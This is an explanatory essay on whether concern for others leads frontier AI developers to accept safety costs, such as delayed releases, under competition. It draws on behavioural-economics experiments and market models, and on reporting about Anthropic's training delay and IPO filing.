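# Whether altruistic motives lead AI developers to bear safety costs under competitive pressure

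## What is a safety cost, and why would an AI developer pay one?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The developers compete for customers, staff, investment and computing power. Several also say their products could gravely harm people who have never bought them. Economists, psychologists and historians of other industries have studied whether concern for such people makes a company more careful than self-interest alone would, and whether that concern lasts under competition.

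A safety cost is the profit, time, market position or capability a developer gives up to lower the risk of harm. Restraint means accepting such a cost when no law requires it. Competitive pressure is the profit or market position a developer loses to rivals when it is slower or more careful than they are.

The most familiar safety cost is a later release, often because testing takes longer. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which follows reporting by Bloomberg, says that in February 2025 Anthropic delayed releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week while staff checked whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer can also withhold a model from most customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic giving some models to selected partners first, and adds that neither company is stopping.

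Safety has costs besides delayed releases. Staff and computing power used for safety can't be used to improve the next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring its models at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. A developer can also turn down sales. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

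Delay is expensive because AI models quickly become outdated. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

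### Harm that falls on other people

A developer bears all of its safety costs but would bear only part of the harm that its caution prevents. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The user gets the images and the developer may get a fee, but the victim bears the psychological and social cost, which the product's price does not include.

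Courts can in principle make the company bear that cost, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that they will do so reliably. Many harms from AI are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is shared among the model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, the organisation that deploys it and the person who uses it. Outsiders also know little about how developers manage risk, which makes fault harder to show. Companies gain less from preventing harms that are harder to link to them.

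Company documents reflect the same division between harm to the company and harm to others. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it filed a prospectus with tens of thousands of words on risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. His register of AI harms includes a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. The objection is a little unfair, since a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it does show how a harm can be serious without appearing in a company's accounts.

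The gap between a developer's losses and everyone else's is wider for very large harms, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra, even though other people lose more. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

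Rivals can also be among the third parties. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation across the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Competitors therefore get part of the benefit of one company's caution without bearing any of the cost.

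### Three reasons to pay

A developer may pay a safety cost because the precaution benefits the developer itself. This benefit is the private return to safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists for investors the losses a safety failure could cause, including legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers. Avoiding those losses is worth money even to a company whose managers care about nobody outside it.

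A developer may also bear a safety cost because its decision-makers care what happens to others. A motive is other-regarding if the person cares about the welfare or treatment of others for its own sake, whether they want a good outcome, want to have done the right thing, or want to do their fair share.

The remaining reason is legal duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act to define which models it covers. Work that these laws require is still a safety cost, but a company that does it is complying with the law rather than exercising restraint.

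At Anthropic, concern for others is partly a legal duty. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets Anthropic's directors put strangers' welfare ahead of some profit, but leaves them to decide how much. The company also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

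### A rule for the decision

A short inequality puts these pieces together. Leaving aside costs that the law makes compulsory, a developer pays a safety cost if

b + aD ≥ c

Here c is the cost and b is the private return, both in dollars. D is the expected harm to others that the developer's restraint prevents, after accounting for how rivals respond. Expected harm is the probability of the harm times its size, so a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000 has a D of $1 billion. The weight a is how much the developer cares about harm to others. It is 0 if the developer ignores other people and 1 if it treats a dollar of harm to a stranger like a dollar of its own loss.

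If b is at least as large as c, the precaution is worth its cost to the developer whatever the value of a. Otherwise, it is worth taking only if a, the developer's concern for others, is at least (c − b)/D.

Suppose that a delay costs $200 million, returns $50 million in customer trust and avoided lawsuits, and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. These figures are invented. For scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator thezvi, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so $200 million is a little more than a day's revenue, or about a ninth of that quarter's adjusted operating profit. The first row of the table works through the example, and the rows below add competition step by step.

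| Situation | c | b | D | Lowest a at which the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival would cause the harm | $200m | $50m | $1,000m | 150/1,000 = 0.15 |
| A rival would cause 80% of the harm anyway | $200m | $50m | $200m | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| Rivalry also doubles the cost of delay | $400m | $50m | $200m | 350/200 = 1.75 |
| Customers also reward the careful firm | $400m | $300m | $200m | 100/200 = 0.5 |

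In the first row, the developer only needs to value a dollar of strangers' losses at 15 cents of its own money for holding back to be worthwhile. In the second row, the developer and its product are the same, but a rival would do most of the same damage if the developer held back. Holding back therefore prevents only a fifth as much harm, so the weight on strangers' losses must be five times as large. This is a partial form of the replacement argument, the claim that holding back is pointless because someone else will do the same thing anyway. It weakens the case for restraint in proportion to how much of the harm the rival would cause. In the third row, customers leave during the delay, and the developer would have to care more about strangers' money than its own, which few people, and even fewer boards, do.

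D is the hardest of these quantities to know because it depends on how rivals react. If they copy the precaution, D can exceed the harm that the developer's own product would have done. If a careless rival takes over the market, D can fall to zero or below. The rule covers only concern about outcomes. Someone who refuses to take part in a harm, whatever others do, gets a satisfaction that does not shrink with D, and may bear the safety cost even where the table predicts they won't.

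The last row is there because competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point in general terms, describing developers who value safety but fear falling behind, and listing liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems as things that can change the outcome. Competition raises b where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and prefer it, because they can switch to a rival and the careless firm loses sales it would have kept as a monopolist.

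*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a developer has a reason to spend on safety without being altruistic. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. An accident damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The supplier doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model. It first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with the firms over fees. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

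Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its safety work creates. Tougher competition also reduces the firms' profits, which can lower total spending on safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, and its main version has a single supplier. The model supports the last row of the table for faults that paying customers notice, but only weakly where the victims are strangers or where several frontier developers are racing one another.

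Safety practices can bring a company a private return through hiring as well as through customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in. Either way, a company that competes for scarce researchers has a selfish reason to adopt it.

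### Why caution alone does not reveal a motive

When a developer bears a safety cost, an observer learns only that b + aD was at least c. The observer may have a rough idea of the cost, c, but the private return, b, is a forecast made inside the company, and D is a guess about rivals and about accidents that have not happened. A developer with a high private return and no concern for others would act the same way as one with a low private return and a great deal of concern.

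Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 shows how little one act can reveal about a developer's motives. Amodei said that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend), and that no specific incident lay behind the decision. The delay looks like a cost, but the company's shares closed 15.9% higher the same day, WSOC-TV reports, which looks like a return. The share price is poor evidence of a return, though. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, notes that a stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. In any case, the motive depends on the return that Amodei and his colleagues expected when they decided, which the share price does not show.

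Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, giving its length as more than a month and its purpose as protecting the company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. This makes it more likely that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It doesn't clarify the motive, because the weights are the company's most valuable property and could also help a criminal or a hostile state do harm.

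A developer's statements about its motives are limited evidence, because each is written for an audience. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A month later, Amodei wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors want to hear that safety costs little, while the public wants to hear that the company has made sacrifices. Outsiders therefore rely on their own opinion of Amodei. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine.

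An act is stronger evidence of altruistic motives when the private return was plainly small or the company expected to lose. Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms comes closer to this than its training delay does. Nolan reports that the company told investors the dispute could significantly damage its reputation and lead customers to put off purchases. But the refusal may also have pleased employees and some buyers, and nobody outside the company can say how much it counted on that.

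We also can't infer from a quick release that a developer is indifferent to strangers, because it may instead think the danger is slight or believe that a rival would do the same damage next month. In the third row of the table, even a developer that counted every dollar of other people's losses as its own would release on schedule, because the $400 million cost of delay exceeds the $250 million benefit.

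## Which motives lead people to pay costs for others?

The weight a in the rule above represents one motive, the wish that other people come to less harm. People also give up money because giving feels good, because others are giving, because someone is watching, or because they think they ought to. People who run AI companies could have any of these motives, and a rival's behaviour affects each one differently.

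### Wanting people to be helped, and wanting to help

A pure altruist cares how others fare, whoever brings it about. Warm glow is the satisfaction people take in their own good act, apart from what the act achieves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, put both into one model of giving to a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, such as clean air. The donor's utility is

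U(x, G, g)

where x is what she keeps for herself, G is the total that everyone gives and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G, and a person moved only by warm glow cares about x and g. Andreoni's "impure altruist" cares about all three.

The two motives lead donors to respond differently to public funding. Suppose the government taxes a donor $100 and passes the money to a charity she already supports. A pure altruist would give $100 less, because that returns both the charity's total funding (G) and her own consumption (x) to where they were. A donor who enjoys giving would lose some of that enjoyment, so she cuts her gift by less. Andreoni concluded that public funding should only partly displace private gifts, which fits what economists see in real donations.

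The replacement argument works on a pure altruist, provided that its facts are right, because all she wants from a delay is less harm. Warm glow adds a term that does not shrink with D:

b + aD + w ≥ c

Here w is the amount of the company's money that the decision-makers would give up for the satisfaction of having held back. In the third row of the earlier table, even a developer with an a of 1 fell $150 million short, so a w of $150 million would close the gap. Few people would spend that much of their own money for that satisfaction, but executives are mostly spending their shareholders' money.

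Warm glow is an unreliable motive for safety work because the feeling need not match how much good an act does. A developer might enjoy making a large, visible sacrifice more than fixing a dull fault, even if the fix would protect more people.

### Is any of it really for others?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether pure altruism exists. According to Daniel Batson's empathy–altruism hypothesis, when people feel empathic concern for someone in need, their ultimate goal is to help that person, and any relief or pride they feel afterwards is a by-product. Rival egoistic explanations are that people help to end their own distress, avoid guilt and shame, or feel good about themselves.

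Batson and colleagues tested the distress explanation in 1981. Participants watched a woman who was apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they declined, some could leave early, while others would have to keep watching. Anyone who only wanted to stop feeling upset should have left if they could. Among participants who could leave early, few of those with little empathy for the woman helped, but most of those with strong empathy did. Robert Cialdini and colleagues replied in 1987 that empathy also makes people sad, and that helping cheers them up. In their experiment, empathic participants helped less if they believed a drug temporarily kept their mood from changing. Batson's group then found that empathic people helped even when they expected something else to cheer them up. The evidence weighs against the distress explanation, but it is hard to rule out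 every private reward.

A more practical problem for AI safety is that people feel more empathy for some people than for others. Batson's group also found that people who had imagined a sick child's feelings were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need. A chief executive may similarly feel more empathy for colleagues in the same building, who would lose their bonuses or jobs if the company fell behind, than for the possible victims of an AI disaster, who are mostly strangers nobody can identify beforehand.

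### Fairness, and doing what others do

Some people will pay to make an outcome more equal. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wrote the utility of person i in a group of n people as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term, xᵢ, is person i's own payoff. Each sum runs over every other person j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of i, and αᵢ measures how much i minds being behind. The second adds up how far others are behind i, and βᵢ measures how much i minds being ahead. Dividing by n − 1 keeps a large group from counting for more than a small one.

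Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind having less than others (α) at least as much as they mind having more (β), and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. In a group of two, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. α has no upper limit. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

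An invented example shows how these preferences affect two developers in a race. The figures are profits in millions of dollars, with the developer's own profit first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| Developer releases | 120, 60 | 80, 80 |

A selfish developer releases whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a developer that dislikes inequality gets 100 from holding back and 120 − 60β from releasing, so it holds back when β is above one third. If the rival releases, the developer gets 80 from releasing and 60 − 60α, which is never more than 60, from holding back. It therefore holds back only if its rival does, and the more it dislikes being behind, the lower its payoff from holding back alone.

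Fehr and Schmidt treat whom people compare themselves with as an empirical question. Executives' dislike of inequality gives them a reason to protect the public only if they compare their gains with the losses of the people their product may hurt, rather than comparing themselves only with rival companies.

Reciprocity also makes restraint depend on rivals, specifically on how they behave. A reciprocator returns both kindness and hostility. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes this from tit-for-tat between people who expect to meet again, because a reciprocator responds even when there is nothing to gain.

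Conditional cooperation means bearing a cost for the common good if others do too. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how common it is among 44 students in Zurich in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* In groups of four, each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. If everyone gave everything, each student would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one student would end up with even more by giving nothing while the others gave.

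Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. A die roll picked one student in each group whose contribution would be taken from the table, while the other three gave the single amounts they had chosen. Any entry in the table could therefore cost a student real money. They played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

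Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave less than the others did. Thirteen students (about 30%) gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Another six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three followed none of these patterns.

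Neither pure altruism nor warm glow explains on its own why people contribute more when others do. A token does the same good in this game however many tokens others give, so a person with either motive would give the same amount each time, as *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this mix of people explains why giving usually declines when groups play repeatedly. For example, suppose three of four developers match the average effort of the others in the previous round, while the fourth makes no effort. If the three start at 10, each sees an average of 6.7 and drops to that, then to 4.4, and to about 1.3 after five rounds, although all three were willing to stay at 10 if the others did.

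Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that even one player who is sure to give nothing can stop everyone from giving in a public goods game played only once. With four players, and a return to each player of 0.4 for every unit given, this is the only equilibrium. Across the experiments they collected, 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round. In another experiment, where players could pay to fine those who held back, about 80% gave everything. Fehr and Schmidt also show that in some markets even people who hate inequality act as though they were selfish.

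### Being seen to be good

Image concern is the wish to appear good, to others or to oneself. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models three gains from doing a good deed: the value the person places on the deed itself, any material reward, and what the deed leads people to believe about them. The model multiplies the third gain by how visible the deed is, so that gain is zero if nobody will know about the deed.

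Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of postal voting in Switzerland as an example. Voting by post was easier, but it also hid who had done their civic duty. Turnout did not rise overall, and in small communities it fell.

Rewards can weaken this motive, because observers can no longer tell whether the person acted out of kindness or for the money. In a Swedish study of 238 people that Bénabou and Tirole describe, 52% of women were willing to become blood donors without pay. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% were willing. When donors could pass the money to a charity, 53% were. Payment had no significant effect on men. Similarly, the more an AI company gains from customers attracted by its safety work, the less credit outsiders give it for caring. If a good reputation brings in customers or recruits, the wish for one is part of b.

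When rivals become careless, a company's desire to protect its image can become a weaker or stronger motive for care, depending on how common care was before. If nearly every company runs a certain test, skipping it is shameful. That shame fades as more companies skip the test, so those that ran it to avoid shame begin to skip it too. If only a few companies run the test, it sets them apart, and this distinction is worth more the fewer companies share it. Bénabou and Tirole derive both cases from the same model.

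People may also do something decent in private to go on thinking well of themselves. They remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their actions.

### Duty, and how people get round it

A person acting from duty thinks that some things are wrong regardless of who else does them. In the philosopher Immanuel Kant's version, the person asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. A Kantian developer in the two-developer example therefore compares 100 with 80, and holds back even while its rival releases. Identity can motivate people in a similar way. *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) summarises a theory in which people gain by acting in line with their idea of who they are and lose by acting against it. Employees who see their company as the careful one would find it painful to release an untested model, but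 those who see it as the best one might find it more painful to come second.

Duty does not depend on what rivals do, but people are good at finding reasons why it does not apply in a particular case. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. People say a harmful act serves a worthy cause, give it a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They say that someone in authority allowed it or that many others took part. They play down the damage or avoid learning about it, and they blame the victims or think of them as less than human. Competition makes several of these excuses easier, because there is nearly always a more careless rival to point to. Even the replacement argument can serve as an excuse. A pure altruist who accepts it releases the model because she has changed her estimate of D, while someone who thought the release was wrong in itself releases it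 because he has found a way to stop thinking about the wrong.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied people who avoid learning whether their choices harm others. In the baseline, a participant chose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1, and both getting $5. In another version, the participant saw only their own payoffs, which were still $6 and $5. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. The participant could click a button to find out which was the case, at no cost.

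*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that 26% of participants took the selfish option in the baseline, where they could see the stranger's payoffs. When those payoffs started out hidden, only 56% of participants clicked to reveal them. Among participants whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the baseline, 63% took the selfish option. Many people who would not knowingly take $4 from a stranger to gain $1 were willing to do it if they had not looked at the stranger's payoffs.

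The finding has held up. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, chose not to learn how their decisions would affect others, though the share ranged from 16% to 73%. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found the same behaviour even when the experimenters couldn't see who chose what, which suggests that people were protecting their opinion of themselves. Grossman and Hua also report that time pressure makes people more likely to stay ignorant, and that far fewer do so when the information appears by default. Both conditions favour ignorance at a company that is in a hurry and runs safety tests only when somebody asks for them.

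People who avoid learning how their choices affect others are not always looking for an excuse to be selfish, however. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) compared choices that affected participants' own money with choices that only divided money between two charities. About 23% stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, and about 20% when it was not. Based on each person's choices across the experiment, about 41% of the decisions to stay ignorant when their own money was at stake fitted excuse-seeking, 33% fitted inattention and 19% fitted a dislike of hard trade-offs. Only about 17% of participants were generous when shown the consequences and selfish when they could avoid seeing them, while 61% were generous both times. When an AI developer has not run a safety test, the reason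 may likewise be only that nobody thought of it.

People behave less selfishly when someone has trusted them, but excuses can undo that too. Regner let one player decide whether to trust another with the same choice, but between €6 and €5. One of 16 trusted players chose selfishly, compared with a third of players who could choose without first being trusted. When two players shared the responsibility, or when chance might have caused the bad outcome, between 38% and 45% of trusted players chose selfishly. These groups were small, and when Regner repeated the baseline with the roles swapped, three of 16 chose selfishly.

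### What each motive predicts for a developer

The table applies each motive separately to a developer that would otherwise accept some safety cost.

| Motive | A rival is ready to release a similar model | Nobody can see the safety work | Rivals start cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | Releases if the rival would do the same harm anyway | Keeps working | Does more where it can fill the gap, less where careless rivals would take its customers |
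| Warm glow | Still holds back | Keeps working, on whatever feels most worthwhile | No change |
| Dislike of inequality with rivals | Releases, so as not to fall behind | Keeps working only if it thinks rivals bear similar costs | Cuts corners too |
| Reciprocity and conditional cooperation | Holds back only if the rival does | Depends on what it believes rivals are doing | Follows them down, and back up if they improve |
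| Image concern | Releases if the rival's release makes its own look normal | Stops, unless it wants to think well of itself | Does less if it feared shame, more if it wanted distinction |
| Duty or identity | Still holds back, unless it finds an excuse | Keeps working | No change, though excuses become easier to find |

Pure altruism has two entries in the last column because safety work takes different forms. If rivals stop funding research that everyone can use, an altruistic developer's own research becomes more valuable. But delaying a release protects fewer people if rivals release early and take the developer's customers.

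Secrecy makes cooperation harder for conditional cooperators, even when all of them are honest. Three companies may each be willing to spend heavily on testing if the others do, but if they can't see each other's work, they have to guess. If each guesses that the others are spending little, it will spend little too, and companies that later learn how little the others spent will feel that their pessimism was justified.

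### From students to executives

These percentages can't safely be applied to decisions at AI companies, where the stakes may be much larger. The students in Zurich earned about $21 each on average, and most participants in Dana and colleagues' experiment were deciding whether to give up a dollar, while a frontier developer may be deciding whether to give up hundreds of millions. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment about climate damage, found signs that hiding information mattered less when people had more to gain from the selfish choice, perhaps because people need fewer excuses when the reward is large.

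Executives also differ from the students that Fischbacher and colleagues studied. Those who founded a company because they feared what AI might do may care more about strangers than the average student does, while those who rose through hard competition may care less. Executives answer to investors and directors, and they decide in groups. They also deal with the same few rivals repeatedly, whereas the students played only once so that nobody could profit from a reputation for cooperating. An AI company that matches a rival's caution may value cooperation in itself or may want to encourage the rival to stay cautious, and these motives are much harder to separate than they were in the Zurich experiment.

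The harm from an AI model is also harder to predict than the harm in the experiments. A participant who clicked the button learned exactly how many dollars a stranger would lose, whereas a developer that runs every test it can think of may still not know whether its model is dangerous, and its own staff may honestly disagree. This uncertainty also gives less honest people a better excuse than any the experiments provided.

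## When does economic theory say that competition cancels ethical motives?

Unlike the students in the Zurich experiment, firms can lose customers to rivals, and economists disagree about whether a manager's concern for strangers can still change what a firm does under that pressure. In some models, people who care about others act exactly as selfish people would. In another, a firm with many rivals takes as much care as a monopolist. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about prices, costs and what a firm can choose.

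### How ethical people can end up acting selfishly

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, treats ethical conduct as something that business owners pay for, and pay less for when their incomes fall. Suppose one shoe manufacturer starts hiring children because they cost less than adults. It lowers its prices, its rivals have to follow, and their owners' incomes drop. Some of those owners then hire children too, even if they dislike child labour as much as before, because they have less money to spend on avoiding it. A firm that was barely surviving has to do the same or close.

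Only practices that save or make money spread in this way. If a firm bribes an official to cut its taxes, its costs fall, and it can undercut honest rivals until they bribe too. If an official demands a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit, the firm's costs rise, so it has a reason to complain to the police. By the same logic, skipping a safety test spreads if it saves time or money, but not if customers punish it.

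Shleifer argues that a firm's ethical conduct depends on its rents, meaning profits beyond what it needs to stay in business. He expects moral pressure to work better on a company like Nike, whose brand lets it charge more, than on a firm without such rents. He is also optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay for more ethical conduct. But this would do little to prevent harms that occur before societies become richer.

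Fehr and Schmidt also describe a market in which fair-minded people act selfishly because none of them can prevent an unfair result. Several bidders each offer one person a share of a fixed sum. She can accept or reject the highest offer. If she accepts, the bidder who made it keeps the rest and the other bidders get nothing. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran this game with nine bidders in four countries, the bidding rose within five or six rounds until she got essentially everything. Splits are far more even when people bargain in pairs. Across several experiments in which one person proposed a split and the other could only accept or reject it, 71% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum.

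Fehr and Schmidt prove that their bidders end up giving everything away, however much they dislike inequality. Suppose the best offer so far is 80%. A fair-minded bidder can't prevent an unequal result by staying out, because somebody else will make the deal. By offering slightly more, she at least gets something herself. Every other bidder can reason the same way, so the offers rise to 100%.

The result reverses under slightly different rules, in which the person can choose any offer and the winning bidder can cancel the deal afterwards, leaving everyone with nothing. A bidder who hates getting less than others may cancel an unequal deal, so an equal offer is safer to accept, and the bidders have less reason to outbid one another. Fairness matters again because one competitor can enforce it. An AI developer that withholds a model is usually in the position of bidders under the original rules,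 since it can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one, though a developer with a long lead has more power over the outcome.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, extend the idea from one auction to a whole economy. Consumers in their model may care about what other people consume or can afford, as long as this concern doesn't change how they rank their own possible purchases. Each consumer is also too small to affect prices. An altruist therefore can't help anyone by shopping differently, so she buys what a selfish person with the same tastes would buy. Prices and purchases are the same as in an entirely selfish economy, and nobody could detect the altruism from market data.

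Joel Sobel, one of Dufwenberg's co-authors, reached a similar result in 2015 for large auctions with anonymous traders. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) trace both results to the assumption that people can affect others only through prices and the quantities they trade. But an AI developer can also affect others through how safely it builds its product. Dufwenberg and colleagues also assume that only consumers have ethical concerns and that firms maximise profit.

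The result has limits even among consumers. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, found that people with social preferences typically no longer act as if selfish when outcomes are uncertain, and that their preferences change market outcomes when there are public goods. AI safety involves both uncertainty and public goods, so the theorem gives little reason to think that competition must cancel concern for others in that setting.

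### A model in which competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole let each supplier choose how ethically to act as well as what to charge. In a simple version of their model, the supplier maximises

[p − k(m) + aW(m)] × Q(p + φ(m))

Here p is the price and m is the level of care, such as how strictly a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Supplying one customer costs k(m), and this care benefits other people by W(m) per customer, in dollars. The weight a is the supplier's concern for others, as in the earlier rule. The function φ(m) is the inconvenience of this care to the customer, also in dollars. It rises with m if customers prefer a careless product and falls if they prefer a careful one. The net price, p + φ(m), adds this inconvenience to the price. Q is the number of customers, which falls as the net price rises, and falls faster when competition is tougher.

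Now write P for the net price. Since p = P − φ(m), the supplier's aim becomes

[P − φ(m) − k(m) + aW(m)] × Q(P)

The level of care, m, now appears only inside the brackets, so whatever the net price, the supplier does best by choosing the m that maximizes aW(m) − φ(m) − k(m). Q doesn't affect this choice, so neither does the strength of competition. Two firms with the same concern for others, the same costs and the same kind of customers choose the same level of care, even if one is a monopolist and the other has twenty rivals.

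An invented example shows why. A chatbot costs $10 a month per customer to run. A precaution would add nothing to that cost, but it would make the chatbot worth 10 cents a month less to each customer and prevent 30 cents of expected harm to strangers. Rivals are identical except that they do not take the precaution.

| Situation | Profit per customer | Customers who leave if the product gets 10 cents worse | Cost of the precaution per customer | Lowest a at which the firm takes it |
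|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition, price $20 | $10 | 1% | 10 cents | 0.33 |
| Strong competition, price falls to $12 | $2 | 5% | 10 cents | 0.33 |
| Strong competition, price stuck at $20 | $10 | 5% | 50 cents | 1.75 |

Under strong competition, five times as many customers leave, but the firm was earning only a fifth as much from each. The two changes cancel exactly because a profit-maximising firm has already set its price so that a small increase would lose as much profit from customers who leave as it would gain from those who stay. In either of the first two rows, the firm can also cut its price by 10 cents and keep all its customers. It then gives up 10 cents per customer to spare strangers 30 cents, whatever its rivals do.

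The price cut is also why the replacement argument fails in this model. In their main version, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that suppliers care about the harm done by the whole industry, including their rivals. A supplier that cuts its price to compensate customers for the extra care doesn't lose any of them to a careless rival, so its caution still does good. The result holds even for a cartel, so letting AI developers agree on prices would, in this model, raise their profits without making them more careful.

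Ponthière and Stevens (2024) object in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* that a level of care can be independent of competition and still be too low. A firm whose *a* is zero does nothing for strangers beyond what its customers, staff or investors will pay for, whether or not it has rivals. The model therefore supports only the claim that weakening competition will not by itself make such a firm careful.

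### When the price cannot move

The result fails in the last row of the table, where a regulator or a contract keeps the price at $20 and customers leave five times as readily. The firm still earns $10 from each customer, but it can't compensate them for the precaution with a discount. The precaution now costs the firm 50 cents per original customer and prevents 28.5 cents of harm, because only 95% of them stay. The firm would take it only if it valued strangers' money well above its own. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when prices are fixed and customers prefer a less ethical product, more competition makes conduct worse. If customers prefer an ethical product, more competition improves conduct, because care is then the only thing a firm can use to attract them.

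Prices can also stick at zero. *Incentives and Ethics* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2019), an earlier version of their work, gives the example of free apps. A firm whose app earns enough from advertising and data would gain by paying people to use it, but bots would sign up to collect the money. The firm therefore keeps the price at zero and competes in other ways, such as by collecting more data than users realise.

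Frontier developers give away basic versions of their chatbots, so they can't offer free users a discount for putting up with more refusals. They could instead offer a better model or more messages a day, which works much like a price cut. A developer that loses money on free users also has less reason to cut corners on safety to keep them, unless it expects them to pay later. Prices can change for subscribers and business customers, so this part of the market fits the model better.

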